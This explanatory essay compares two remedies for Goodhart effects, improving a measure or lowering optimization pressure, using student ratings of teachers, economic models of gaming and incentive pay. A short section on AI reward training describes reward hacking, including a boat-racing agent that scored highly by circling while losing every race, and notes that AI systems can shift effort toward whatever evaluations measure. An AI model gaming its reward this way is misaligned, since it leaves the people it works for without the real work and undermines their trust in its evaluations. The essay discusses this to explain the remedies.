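# Optimizing Less or Measuring Better: Two Remedies for Goodhart Effects

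## What are the two remedies, and how can they be told apart?

A Goodhart effect, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when pursuing a score as a target weakens or reverses its link to the goal it stands for. For example, a teacher can raise their student ratings without teaching any better. Remedies fall into two broad families. One improves the measure so that the score follows the goal more closely. The other leaves the measure unchanged and reduces the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly people (or an AI system in training) push for a higher score.

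Many universities ask students to fill in a questionnaire about the teacher at the end of a course and turn the answers into a score. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for good teaching, which nobody can measure directly. Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018), in *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, tested how easily something irrelevant could change the score. They randomly split 118 third-year medical students into 20 groups for a session of an emergency medicine course. Ten groups had free access to 500 grams of chocolate cookies, and ten had none. The teachers and the material were the same for everyone. The 112 students who completed the form gave the teachers an average of 113.4 points with cookies and 109.2 without. Students with cookies also rated the course material more highly. The four-point gap is small in absolute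 terms but fairly large relative to the spread between students, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The Sundial's *Many people love chocolate, but could it change your mind* describes an earlier experiment in which a stranger handed out chocolate with the forms. Ratings rose there too, so gratitude to the teacher is probably not the whole explanation.

The cookie trial by Hessler and colleagues measured manipulability, which is how far a score can rise without any improvement in the goal. A Goodhart effect also needs someone who wants a higher score, and nobody in the trial had anything to gain from one. *老师给学生发红包求“好评”* (孙, 2026), a Chinese news feature about teachers who send students cash for good reviews, describes several teachers who wanted better ratings. One linear algebra lecturer sent small cash gifts to the course group chat while the rating system was open. The student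 who described this got eight fen, about one US cent, and rated the lecturer badly anyway. At another university, a lecturer who had not yet settled the final grades asked the class for "reciprocity" and suggested that the rating they gave might become the class's average mark. A student there gave all her teachers high ratings, including this one, whom she would otherwise have rated low. These are anecdotes from pseudonymous students, so they show how teachers can push a rating up but not how many do.

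Lenient grading is the subtler way to raise ratings. Stroebe, reviewing the research, argues that students give better ratings to easy courses and generous graders, so universities that use ratings in hiring and promotion encourage grade inflation. *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025) reports that the faculty voted in 2008 to make ratings compulsory, that the scores then seemed to carry more weight, and that worries about them now affect how instructors grade. (It also lists several other causes for the rise in A grades, from 24% of all grades in 2005 to 60.2% in 2025.) Yet grades predicted ratings only weakly, and workload did not predict them at all. Pressure can evidently change how instructors grade even when lenient grading barely raises ratings, as long as they believe it works. They may not be entirely wrong, because Fox News reported that after the share of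 As fell to 53.4% the following autumn, some instructors told Claybaugh that their ratings had gone down.

### Goodhart's wording and Strathern's

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary targets, and each country picked the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In his own account, reposted by a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

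The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from a later work, *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a better slogan than Goodhart's wording, but it makes being a target a yes-or-no matter. Goodhart spoke of pressure, which comes in degrees, so an institution can reduce it without abandoning the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which sorts Goodhart effects into four kinds by their mechanism, likewise states that how much the effects matter depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy.

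### A test for telling them apart

One way to tell the remedies apart is to compare how the old and new arrangements treat the same conduct, such as one lecturer's teaching over one term. If the same teaching now receives a different score, the institution has changed the measure. If the score is the same but has smaller consequences, the institution has lowered the pressure. This test identifies what changed but not whether the change was an improvement, since a university can reword a bad question and make it worse.

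Rewording a question is the clearest example of changing the measure. Suppose a university drops "How satisfied were you with this lecturer?" and asks instead how often the lecturer returned work with useful comments. A charming lecturer who never marks anything will then score lower for the same teaching. Statistical corrections also change the measure, although the questionnaire stays the same. Greenwald and Gillmore (1997), in *Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings*, concluded from University of Washington data that lenient grading inflates ratings, and proposed a correction to remove the inflation. Correction may be justified even when nobody is gaming the ratings, because a lecturer's score depends partly on who enrols. Patterson, Stoddard and Urdaneta (2025), in *‘Sorting’ Out Gender Discrimination and Disadvantage*, found that students differ in how generously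 they rate and in how they treat male and female instructors, and that the harsher and more biased raters cluster in certain fields and courses.

Formative-only use lowers the pressure. The university collects the same student ratings but gives them to the lecturer only as feedback, never using them to decide pay, promotion or dismissal. Shehata (2026), in *When university metrics backfire*, makes a similar proposal. In 52 interviews with academics and managers at 18 UK business schools, she found them responding strategically to metrics, including student satisfaction systems. She urged universities to treat metrics as diagnostic tools and not as final judgments. Her proposal is milder than a strict formative-only rule, since she would still let metrics inform accountability alongside peer review and other evidence. Consequences already vary widely between institutions. At one college in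 the feature by 孙, a lecturer who scores below 70 gets a chance to observe colleagues' classes and loses the job if the ratings stay too low. At another, a lecturer with a poor rating has to write a summary, and one with a top rating receives 1,000 yuan.

This case is complicated because students do the scoring. They may answer more frankly once they know that nobody's job depends on the result, and the same teaching would then receive a different score. It makes sense to classify a remedy by what the institution changed directly, here the consequences, and to treat the franker answers as an effect of the remedy.

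A capped weight also lowers the pressure. If student ratings, on a scale of 100, make up 40% of the points in a pay decision and the university caps them at 10%, a lecturer who gains ten rating points gains one point in the decision instead of four. The ratings are unchanged. This is a pure case of lowering the pressure if the other 30% goes into fixed pay, but if it goes to another score, the arrangement is a combination of scores rather than a simple cap.

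Combining measures applies both remedies at once. Suppose the university averages the student rating with a rating from a colleague who sits in on the class. A lecturer with 90 from students and 70 from the colleague now scores 80 for the same teaching, so the measure has changed. Ten extra points from students also add only five to the average, so the pressure on the student rating has halved. Whether this looks like better measurement or weaker optimization depends on whether one looks at the combined score or the student rating. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, recommends combining imperfect measures because the combination can relate more closely to the goal, which is a measurement benefit. If a combination works, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the new information or the weaker incentive was responsible.

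Secret and rotating formulas are mixed for a different reason. Suppose a university draws up several formulas for combining the answers on the form and picks one at random each year. The measure changes, so the same teaching can receive a different score from one year to the next. The lecturer also does not know which answers will count, and so gains less on average by working on any one of them. The stakes are as high as before, but the lecturer is less able to target the score. If the university merely hides the formula it already uses, the scores do not change and only the lecturer's ability to target them is reduced. Manheim makes the same point about candidates for tenure, who will distort a metric less if they cannot tell which metrics the committee will use, though he adds that secrecy obviously reduces fairness and transparency.

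An institution can also improve its measurement while increasing the pressure to optimize. Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, in 孙's account, recently gave three popular lecturers prizes of 100,000 yuan each, and during the selection it sent teaching inspectors to 101 courses for a total of 521 visits. Inspectors add information that student votes lack, but a prize of that size raises the stakes. Because the scheme changed both at once, someone who looked only at its results would learn little about either remedy.

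### The same two remedies in AI training

Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they train a model by reward. The model being trained is called the policy, because one can regard it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy produces responses, a second model called the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers train the reward model on human judgments of responses to predict how well people would rate a new one, since asking people every time would be slow and expensive. OpenAI, explaining how it trained models such as GPT-3, describes the reward model's predictions as a proxy for things like helpfulness and factual accuracy. The reward model corresponds to the questionnaire in the university example, and the policy to the lecturer. Like lecturers, software can raise a score without doing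 the job. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, cite a program trained on a boat-racing game that collected a high score by circling in a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

The same test applies to reward models. If developers build a better reward model, the same response receives a different score, so they have changed the measure. Alternatively, they can keep the reward model and add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model before reward training. The penalty grows with the distance between the two policies, usually measured by KL divergence. It doesn't assess whether a response is good, though it can look like a second score in an average. The reward model scores every response as before, but the penalty offsets some of the gain from moving far from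 the reference policy to raise those scores, so it lowers the pressure. AI researchers have drawn much the same distinction. Everitt and colleagues considered giving the learning system richer data about what its designers want, and separately using randomness to "blunt the agent's optimisation". They found that richer data could sometimes deal completely with systematic errors in the reward, and that randomness could deal with errors partially, under some assumptions. OpenAI also warns against optimizing a proxy too much, and hopes that better reward modeling will let it optimize further before the true objective suffers.

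### What it means for a remedy to hold up

A remedy works if the score stays informative, the underlying work does not suffer, and the arrangement lasts. It can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so a rise in the score alone does not show whether the remedy works.

An informative score still separates better work from worse. 孙 reports that in one semester of 2023–24 at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, 98.71% of students took part in the ratings, and undergraduates' scores for courses all fell between 88.48 and 96.74. The scores may be this close because the teaching was uniformly excellent. Checking that would mean comparing the ratings with something the teachers were not trying to raise, such as their students' results in later courses. For a reward model, the equivalent check is to compare its scores with careful human judgment of the responses it scores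 highly.

The work can get worse even while the scores look good. At the college with the 70-point threshold, a music lecturer whose students complained that her classes were too serious decided to let them do as they liked and downloaded books on stand-up comedy. The college dismissed her before she could carry out this plan, which might well have raised her ratings. Removing the stakes from a score can also do harm, if teachers then stop making the effort that the score used to reward.

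A remedy also has to last. Claybaugh recalls that Princeton and Wellesley once limited how many A grades an instructor could award in a course. Although such limits are called caps, they changed the measure, because the same essay could now receive a lower grade. Within ten years, both faculties had voted to lift the limits. No faculty votes on a remedy in AI training, but it has to keep working as training continues and the policy gets better at finding outputs that the reward model overrates.

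## When does weaker optimization help, and when does a better measure help more?

The choice between the remedies depends on why the score diverges from the goal. If the top scorers are partly lucky, a better measure helps, but giving scores less weight only means choosing worse people. If the top scorers are gaming the score, both remedies help, and giving the score less weight even makes it more accurate. If the score leaves out important work, weak incentives can be best no matter how accurate the score is.

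### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect. In the first, the regressional kind, the score is the goal plus random error, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a large error. The best-rated lecturer in a university is probably a good teacher who also drew a generous group of students. A better measure addresses the cause by shrinking the error, while choosing less strictly leaves every score as noisy as before. No measure is exact, so the effect never disappears completely.

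An extremal effect occurs when pursuing high scores leads to cases where the score no longer relates to the goal as it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. A statistical model can fail in the same way if someone fits a straight line to ordinary cases, where the true curve is too slight to notice, and then uses the line to choose among extreme cases, where the curve matters a great deal. Weaker optimization addresses the cause of this effect, because it keeps choices within the range where people have checked the score against the goal. A better measure would also work, but building one requires data from the extreme range, which may not exist until someone makes choices in that range.

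Causal Goodhart effects come from acting on something that accompanies the goal without producing it. Suppose a university notices that its best lecturers hold long office hours and orders everyone to do the same. Office hours then no longer distinguish good lecturers from bad ones, and the teaching may not improve at all. A better measure addresses the cause if it changes only when the goal does, as a test of what students can do a year later might. Weaker optimization only limits the size of the mistake. That can still help, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that extreme interventions can work less well than moderate ones. For example, a developer who fills a windy site with windmills may slow the wind enough to make the forecast used to choose the site inaccurate.

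Adversarial effects require a second party with its own aims. The standard example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Another is the lecturer who sent cash to the class chat. To game a measure this way, people need a motive and a means. Lower stakes weaken the motive, and a score that is harder to manipulate removes some of the means, so both remedies address the cause.

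These kinds often occur together, so an institution can rarely be sure that it faces only one of the four. For example, a lecturer who knows which courses attract generous raters and asks to teach them is exploiting what would otherwise be random error. However, the two purest cases, luck and gaming, are simple enough to work out in numbers.

### Luck: hiring the best of a hundred

Suppose a university hires the lecturer with the highest past rating out of 100 applicants, and nobody has gamed the ratings. Each rating is the applicant's true value as a teacher plus an independent error. Value and error are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation better than the average applicant. Because value and error vary equally, a high rating is, on average, half value and half luck. The highest of the 100 ratings averages 3.55, so the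 lecturer hired has an expected value of 1.77.

The university could select less hard by looking at only 10 applicants, drawn at random. The top score then averages 2.18 and the winner's expected value is 1.09. On average, the university hires a worse lecturer, although the winner's score now exaggerates their value by 1.09 instead of 1.77. It can get an unbiased forecast of the new lecturer's value by halving the score, so it has no reason to hire someone with a lower score.

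Suppose instead that the university keeps all 100 applicants and halves the error variance, for instance by averaging ratings from twice as many courses. On average, two-thirds of a score's distance above the average is now value. The expected top score falls to 3.07, but the winner's expected value rises to 2.05. Someone who saw only the scores would think the winners had gotten worse. To reach 2.05 with the old ratings, the university would need a little over 300 applicants. With 100 applicants, even a perfect measure would raise the expected value only to 2.51.

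So in this case a better measure gains value, and weaker selection only loses it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the pattern benign. When goal and error are both normally distributed, raising the score needed to qualify pushes the correlation between score and goal among those who qualify toward zero, but their average goal keeps rising. A near-zero correlation in that group is therefore weak evidence that an institution is selecting too hard. This conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed, and where enormous errors are fairly common, harder selection can lower the average goal.

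### Gaming: a model with both remedies in it

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse the opposite case, in which the score contains no luck and all of the error comes from gaming. They have search engines, credit scores and college admissions in mind, but the model fits student ratings just as well. Each lecturer has a natural quality η (eta), which is the rating they would receive if nothing depended on it. Each also has a gaming ability γ (gamma), which covers both skill at raising a rating and willingness to try. The university sees only the rating

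x = η + m·w·γ

where w is the weight that its decision puts on the rating and m is the manipulability of the rating. Gaming grows with w because an extra rating point is worth more to the lecturer when the decision depends on it more. In one version of the model, the cost of pushing up a rating rises with the square of the push, and a lecturer who weighs that cost against the benefit will push by exactly m·w·γ.

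The university then makes a decision, such as the size of a raise, equal to w·x plus a constant. It wants the raise to match the lecturer's natural quality, and its loss is the average squared gap between the two. Putting the formula for x into the decision gives a gap of m·w²·γ − (1−w)·η, plus the constant. If quality and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, and the university chooses the constant so that its decisions are right on average, the loss is

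(1−w)² + m²w⁴.

The (1−w)² term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences between lecturers. The m²w⁴ term is the loss from rewarding gaming. The weight w is raised to the fourth power because a larger weight both encourages lecturers to game the rating and makes the gamed rating count for more in the decision.

When m = 1, the loss is 1.00 whether the university ignores ratings and gives everyone the same raise (w = 0) or takes ratings at face value (w = 1). A naive university could easily choose w = 1. It collects ratings in a year when nothing depends on them, finds that they match quality perfectly, and gives them full weight. Lecturers then game the ratings, and because gaming now accounts for half of the variation, the raises are no more accurate than identical ones.

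A less naive university would check the weight again by regressing quality on the gamed ratings, which now gives 0.5. Once it adopts that weight, lecturers game less, the ratings track quality better, and the next regression gives 0.8. Further rounds give 0.61 and then 0.73, with smaller swings each time, until the weight settles at 0.68. When the university uses that weight, regressing quality on the resulting ratings gives 0.68 again. Frankel and Kartik call this the fixed point. Its loss is 0.318, less than a third of the loss at full weight.

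Their main result is that the university should lower the weight further. A weight of 0.68 makes the best possible use of the ratings the university receives, so a slightly lower weight uses them almost as well. But lowering the weight also immediately reduces gaming, which improves the ratings. The loss is smallest, at 0.289, when the weight is 0.59.

The other remedy is to make the ratings half as manipulable. With m = 0.5, the loss at full weight is 0.25, slightly lower than the loss from using the best weight alone. Combining the two remedies, with a new best weight of 0.77, reduces the loss to 0.141. Frankel and Kartik report the weights 0.68 and 0.59 in their example. The losses and the figures for m = 0.5 are calculated from their formulas.

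| Arrangement | Manipulability (m) | Weight (w) | Share of variation in ratings due to quality | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the ratings | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Full weight | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Repeated re-estimation | 1 | 0.68 | 68% | 0.318 |
| Best committed weight | 1 | 0.59 | 74% | 0.289 |
| Less manipulable ratings, full weight | 0.5 | 1 | 80% | 0.25 |
| Less manipulable ratings, re-estimation | 0.5 | 0.85 | 85% | 0.152 |
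| Less manipulable ratings, best committed weight | 0.5 | 0.77 | 87% | 0.141 |

### What the numbers imply for the choice

A lower weight makes the score itself more accurate, because lecturers behave differently under less pressure. With the same questionnaire, the share of variation in ratings that reflects quality rises from 50% at full weight to 74% at the best committed weight. This is the big difference from the case of luck, where selecting less hard did not make the errors any smaller.

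How much a measure must improve to beat a lower weight depends on the weight the university starts with. If it gives ratings full weight, moving to the best weight removes about 71% of the loss, and a new questionnaire would have to cut manipulability by about 46% to do as well. A university that already re-estimates its weight has most of that gain, so lowering the weight further to the best value reduces the loss by only 0.029, and cutting manipulability by about 10% would do the same. Lowering the weight therefore helps a lot when a university takes a gamed score at face value, but after that even a modest improvement in the measure can help more than lowering the weight further.

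The remedies also interact, because a less manipulable score deserves more weight (0.77 instead of 0.59 in this example). If the university improved its ratings but kept the old weight of 0.59, it would lose 0.199 instead of 0.141. An institution that caps the weight of a bad score and later replaces the score should therefore revisit the cap. Restraint also matters less with the better score, as the gap between re-estimation and the best committed weight shrinks from 0.029 to 0.011.

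Lowering the weight compares better with improving the measure when the effort that lecturers waste on gaming also counts. In the version of the model where gaming takes effort, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.59 cuts the wasted effort by about 65%, while halving manipulability at full weight cuts it by 50%. Frankel and Kartik's university cares only about accurate decisions, and they note that a university that also cared about wasted effort would choose an even lower weight.

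Frankel and Kartik explain that m can also stand for the stakes, meaning how much lecturers care about the decision, so a fall in m does not always mean that the measure has improved. If raises mattered less to lecturers, say because they could earn as much elsewhere, gaming would fall just as it does when the questionnaire is harder to manipulate. The model gives the same result in both cases, so a university cannot use it to decide whether to spend money on a better questionnaire or on making the outcome matter less.

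Formative-only use also fits Frankel and Kartik's model poorly. It gives the ratings a weight of zero, so they are perfectly accurate but no decision uses them. By the model's criterion, this is as bad as full weight when m = 1 and worse when m is smaller. The case for formative-only use has to rest on benefits the model omits, such as what lecturers learn from honest feedback.

### Where the model stops applying

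The best weight, 0.59, works only if lecturers believe that the university will keep it despite good evidence for a higher one. Once the university adopts 0.59, lecturers game less, and its own statisticians can show that a weight of 0.74 is now justified. A promotion committee will then find 0.59 hard to defend. If the committee raises the weight, lecturers learn to expect that, gaming returns, and the weight drifts back to 0.68.

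Competition can undo the benefit of weaker optimization. A large search engine can discourage website owners' tricks by making its rankings respond less to them, because the owners tailor the tricks to that engine. One small college among hundreds can't stop applicants from studying to the test, so if it underused test scores, it would only choose worse students than its rivals. Frankel and Kartik suggest that more competitive college sectors will have less accurate admissions, and that only government intervention or collusion would reduce the weight colleges put on test scores.

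Gaming does damage in this model only because people differ in how much they do it. If every lecturer brought the same cookies to the last class, all ratings would rise by about the same amount and the university could subtract it. When only some do, the university can't tell whether a high rating reflects good teaching or cookies. Another option, then, is to even out the ability to game, for example by giving every applicant the test preparation that only some can now afford. This has the same effect in the formula as lowering m.

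The example also assumed that quality and gaming ability are unrelated, but they may well be related. Frankel and Kartik think that good preparation and good test coaching tend to go together, because richer families can provide both, while online sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In both cases, the committed weight is below the re-estimated one. But when good quality goes with little gaming, commitment can help much more than it did in the worked example. At the extreme, re-estimation is hardly more accurate than ignoring the data, and the committed weight is almost perfectly accurate.

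Gaming ability may also be worth something to a college, since a student who is good at preparing for tests may do well in later courses for the same reason. Frankel and Kartik consider a college that wants to admit people partly for that ability. Under their formula, with m = 1 and no correlation, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college is looking for, the best weight is higher than the re-estimated one and the advice to hold back reverses.

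### Several scores at once

Most institutions combine several measures, some easier to game than others. Frankel and Kartik recommend reducing the weight most on those that are easiest to game. A credit score should rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of their credit limit they are using, if the history is harder to fake. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) works out the weights for the case where one organisation sees all the measures and publishes a single combined score, which another uses to make a decision. His main example is a bank using scores from the credit-scoring company FICO.

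This arrangement partly solves the commitment problem. The bank might like to promise not to rely on an easily gamed feature, but it would use the feature if it could see it. Because it sees only the combined score, it cannot put the missing weight back. It could still scale the whole score up or down, though. To prevent that, the score has to be right on average, so a company that underweights one feature must overweight another. The features to underweight most, relative to what the bank would choose after the fact, are those where people differ most in gaming ability and those that would be most informative if nobody gamed them. The informative features should still get plenty of weight in absolute terms, but less than the bank would choose, because people have more reason to game a feature that counts for a lot.

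The gains from adjusting a score's weights can be small. Ball illustrates his results with two equally informative features, one of which has up to twice the spread in gaming ability of the other. At that upper end, calculating from his formulas gives weights of 0.34 and 0.28 for a bank that sees both features, and 0.35 and 0.27 for the best combined score. Using the score lowers the bank's loss from 0.3770 to 0.3765, on a scale where ignoring both features loses 1. A bank that could commit to its own rule would lower it to 0.3747. With no gaming, the loss would be 0.333, so changing the weights recovers very little of the damage here, although it should recover more where gaming is more severe. In a profile by MIT, Ball says that adjusting the weights may improve a score but cannot completely eliminate the effects of strategic behaviour.

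There is some evidence that accounting for gaming helps in practice. Ball cites a field experiment in which Björkegren and colleagues estimated a model much like his and used it to derive a decision rule, which did better than one trained without regard to manipulation. This result supports the large change from taking gamed data at face value to accounting for gaming, but it does not isolate the effect of the much smaller change from re-estimating a weight to committing to one.

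### Work that nobody measures

In Frankel and Kartik's main model, all effort to raise a score is wasted. Real incentives can also produce useful work, such as better-prepared lectures, and a lower weight on the score might reduce it. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that if the effort is useful, the university should choose a higher weight, possibly above the re-estimated one. But paying for one kind of effort can draw people away from another, which is a separate reason for weak incentives.

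Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, make the argument with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in speaking and writing, and to drill what the tests covered. Suppose that a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The best incentive on the test score is then proportional to

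value of extra work on basic skills − (value of extra work on thinking × thinking work displaced).

Suppose an extra hour teaching basic skills is worth 1 and takes half an hour away from teaching thinking. If an hour teaching thinking is also worth 1, the net value of the incentive is 0.5, and some test-based pay makes sense. If it is worth 2, the net value is zero and the school should pay a flat salary. If it is worth 3, the school would do best to penalise high test scores, provided teachers could not respond by deliberately lowering them. If teaching basic skills instead makes it easier to teach thinking, the incentive should be stronger than it would be for basic skills alone.

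Holmström and Milgrom then divide the net value by a number that grows with the noise in the test and with the teacher's dislike of risk. A less noisy test therefore justifies a stronger incentive when the net value is positive. When the net value is zero, the best incentive stays at zero even with a perfect test of basic skills, because that test still doesn't measure the neglected work, but measuring that work does help. They show more generally that incentives for one task should weaken as competing tasks become harder to measure, so a school that found a good way to assess thinking could reward basic skills more strongly too. A school should spend its testing budget first on the subjects it cannot yet assess, even if its existing tests are rough.

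The argument for weaker incentives is strongest when the unmeasured work is essential. Holmström and Milgrom describe a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The builder can put the same effort into either speed or care. Any bonus for finishing on time makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on care, so the builder puts all the effort into speed and the job is worthless. With a fixed fee, the builder gains nothing by favouring either and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The fixed fee is best here even if the builder doesn't mind risk. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems, which can shift effort toward whatever their evaluations measure.

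This explains why formative-only use can be right in one setting and wasteful in another. Frankel and Kartik's university wants to know who is good, so ignoring a usable score makes its decisions worse. Holmström and Milgrom's school wants the work done, and paying by the score would harm work that the score does not record. Many institutions want both and have to judge which problem is bigger. A university has more reason to use the ratings to choose one prizewinner than to set everyone's pay, because the prize has much less effect on what most lecturers do.

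Some patterns in business fit the theory. Holmström and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. A manager on commission might neglect the long-term condition of a business that somebody else owns, because that condition is hard to measure. Electronics firms were more likely to employ salespeople directly, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. These comparisons of existing arrangements do not show what would happen if a company changed its managers' pay, because owners differ from employees in many ways besides their incentives.

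In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concluded more bluntly than he had 25 years earlier that it is typically best to avoid strong financial incentives within firms, and sometimes to do without performance pay altogether. His example was the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to raise their bonuses. He had met the problem in his first job, collecting data for a model to guide investment at the Finnish company Ahlstrom. The factories wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. He recommended abandoning the company-wide model and building small ones to help each factory with its own planning. In the terms used here, he proposed moving from a high-stakes score toward formative use.

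Holmström and Milgrom also suggest changing the jobs themselves. If one teacher can take basic skills and another can take higher-order thinking, the school can reward the first by test results and pay the second a salary, and neither teacher has a reason to neglect part of the job. This changes neither the test nor the strength of the incentive on basic skills. It works only if the tasks can be separated, and often they can't. A university could have one person teach a course and another set the exam, but it could hardly divide being clear and being demanding between two lecturers.

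The case for a flat salary assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom make this assumption because people may enjoy work up to a point, and they stress that it matters far more when a job has several tasks than when it has one. A teacher on a flat salary who still teaches a full day can balance basic skills against thinking. If the teacher does only the bare minimum, there is little effort to balance, and rewarding even a narrow test might be better than rewarding nothing. How much people work after an incentive ends is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between a surgeon and a warehouse worker.

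## What is gained and lost when less depends on a score?

People tend to rate others somewhat more candidly when less depends on the rating, but those being assessed may put less effort into whatever the score covers. The evidence for greater candour is strongest among managers rating their staff, while students rating their teachers show little sign of it. The best evidence of lost effort comes from British general practices and Welsh schools, where the scores came from medical records and exam results rather than ratings.

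### Managers rating their staff

A manager who rates an employee for a pay decision has reasons to be generous. A low rating may cost the employee a raise and start an argument, and the two still have to work together afterwards. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, combined 22 experiments with a total sample of 57,775. The experiments compared ratings given for decisions such as pay or promotion with ratings given for research or feedback. Ratings for decisions were a quarter of a standard deviation higher, or about a third (0.32) after a correction for the unreliability of ratings. Even the uncorrected difference would lift an average employee above roughly 60% of colleagues rated for research.

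The effect varied widely between settings. It was 0.41 in real workplaces and 0.09 in laboratories, 0.50 when the raters came from organisations and 0.22 when they were students, and 0.40 when superiors rated subordinates but 0.09 when subordinates rated superiors. Some of these groups contain few studies, and Jawahar and Williams call the comparisons tentative, but the pattern makes sense because the raters who inflate most are those who will have to live with the consequences of a low rating. The estimated range of true effects ran from −0.46 to 1.11, so in some settings stakes probably make raters harsher. Jawahar and Williams note that managers sometimes mark down a rebellious subordinate who is otherwise doing well.

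Inflation, like gaming, makes ratings less accurate only when it raises some people's ratings more than others', or when so many people reach the top of the scale that the differences disappear. One check is whether two supervisors agree about the same employee. In a database of 224 samples, the estimated correlation between two supervisors' ratings of overall performance was 0.61 when the ratings were for research and 0.45 when they were for administrative decisions. The difference is substantial, but the two estimates come from different samples, which may differ in other ways too.

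Two supervisors can agree because they share a prejudice, so agreement doesn't show that their ratings are accurate. Stronger evidence would be that low-stakes ratings correlate better with a separate measure of the employee, but the findings Jawahar and Williams review are mixed. Job interviews predicted research ratings better than administrative ones (0.47 against 0.36). Two mental ability tests predicted administrative ratings better (0.83 against 0.57), though the administrative figure comes from only 581 people. Personality measures predicted both about equally well. Lower stakes clearly make managers less generous and probably make their ratings more consistent, but it is less certain that they make the ratings more accurate.

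A company could keep using the ratings to set pay and add a second supervisor, which would improve consistency about as much as removing the stakes. The standard formula for averaging raters implies that the mean of two supervisors' administrative ratings has a reliability of 0.62, slightly above the 0.61 for a single research rating. But the formula does not account for a distortion that both supervisors share, such as a wish to protect a popular colleague, and lower stakes might also reduce that.

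The extra candour is also hard to use. A company could collect ratings "for research" and then set pay by them, but Jawahar and Williams observe that this would work at most once and could be dishonest. Candid ratings can help employees improve, or help a company find out whether its hiring tests work. But once ratings are used to set pay, managers again have their old reasons to inflate them.

### Students rating their teachers

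Students usually rate teachers anonymously at the end of a course, so they have less to fear from giving a low score. In *The Influence of Different Directions on Student Ratings of Instruction*, Centra (1975) tested whether they are still more lenient when a teacher's career is at stake. In 41 classes, he told every other student that the ratings would count toward tenure, salary or promotion, and told the rest that only the instructor would use them, to improve. He expected the first group to give higher ratings, but the differences were neither especially large nor consistent.

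Other experiments differ on whether students rate more favourably or more harshly when they know the ratings have an administrative use. Aleamoni and Hexner, in *A review of the research on student evaluation*, found that students who knew rated the course and the instructor more favourably on every aspect. *The influence of differing administrative instructions on student ratings of instructors* (2009) reports an experiment with ten graduate teaching assistants in which students who knew were harsher, but the difference accounted for less than 3% of the variation in ratings.

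A larger trial at Ohio State University suggests that high stakes might even make students fairer. In *Mitigating implicit bias in student evaluations*, Genetin, Chen and colleagues (2022) reminded some students at the top of the form that their opinions affect annual reviews, promotion and tenure. Their plan for the trial, *Implicit Bias in Student Evaluations*, covered 400 volunteer instructors and 24,861 students, of whom they expected about 14,000 to end up in the data. The reminder raised the average scores of instructors from racial and ethnic minorities. If students had been underrating these instructors, higher stakes made the ratings more accurate, the opposite of what the research on managers would suggest. But the finding is fragile, because a longer message that added a warning about unconscious bias to the same reminder had no significant effect. The University of British Columbia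 (UBC, 2024) ran a trial with 919 students in 41 course sections that also raised career effects and bias, and called the results inconclusive.

These experiments give little reason to expect that students will become much more candid if a university stops using their ratings for promotion. Centra and the Ohio State team gave different messages to students in the same class, so the teaching, grading and any cookies were the same for both groups. The experiments therefore isolate how students respond to the stakes, but they can't show whether lecturers would stop grading leniently or sending cash to the class chat once the ratings no longer affected their careers.

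### Two universities that restricted student ratings

In 2018 an arbitrator ruled on a dispute between Ryerson University in Toronto, now Toronto Metropolitan University, and its faculty association. The university's *Arbitration award concerning Faculty Course Survey* (2018) explains that it could no longer use student ratings to measure teaching effectiveness for promotion or tenure. It had to replace the numerical scale with letters and drop the question asking whether the faculty member was effective overall. It also began to report how many students chose each answer instead of averages. Tenure and promotion committees could still consider the ratings as evidence of students' experience, although the case is often cited as a ban. The ruling therefore limited what the ratings could be used to show, but fell well short of restricting them to formative use.

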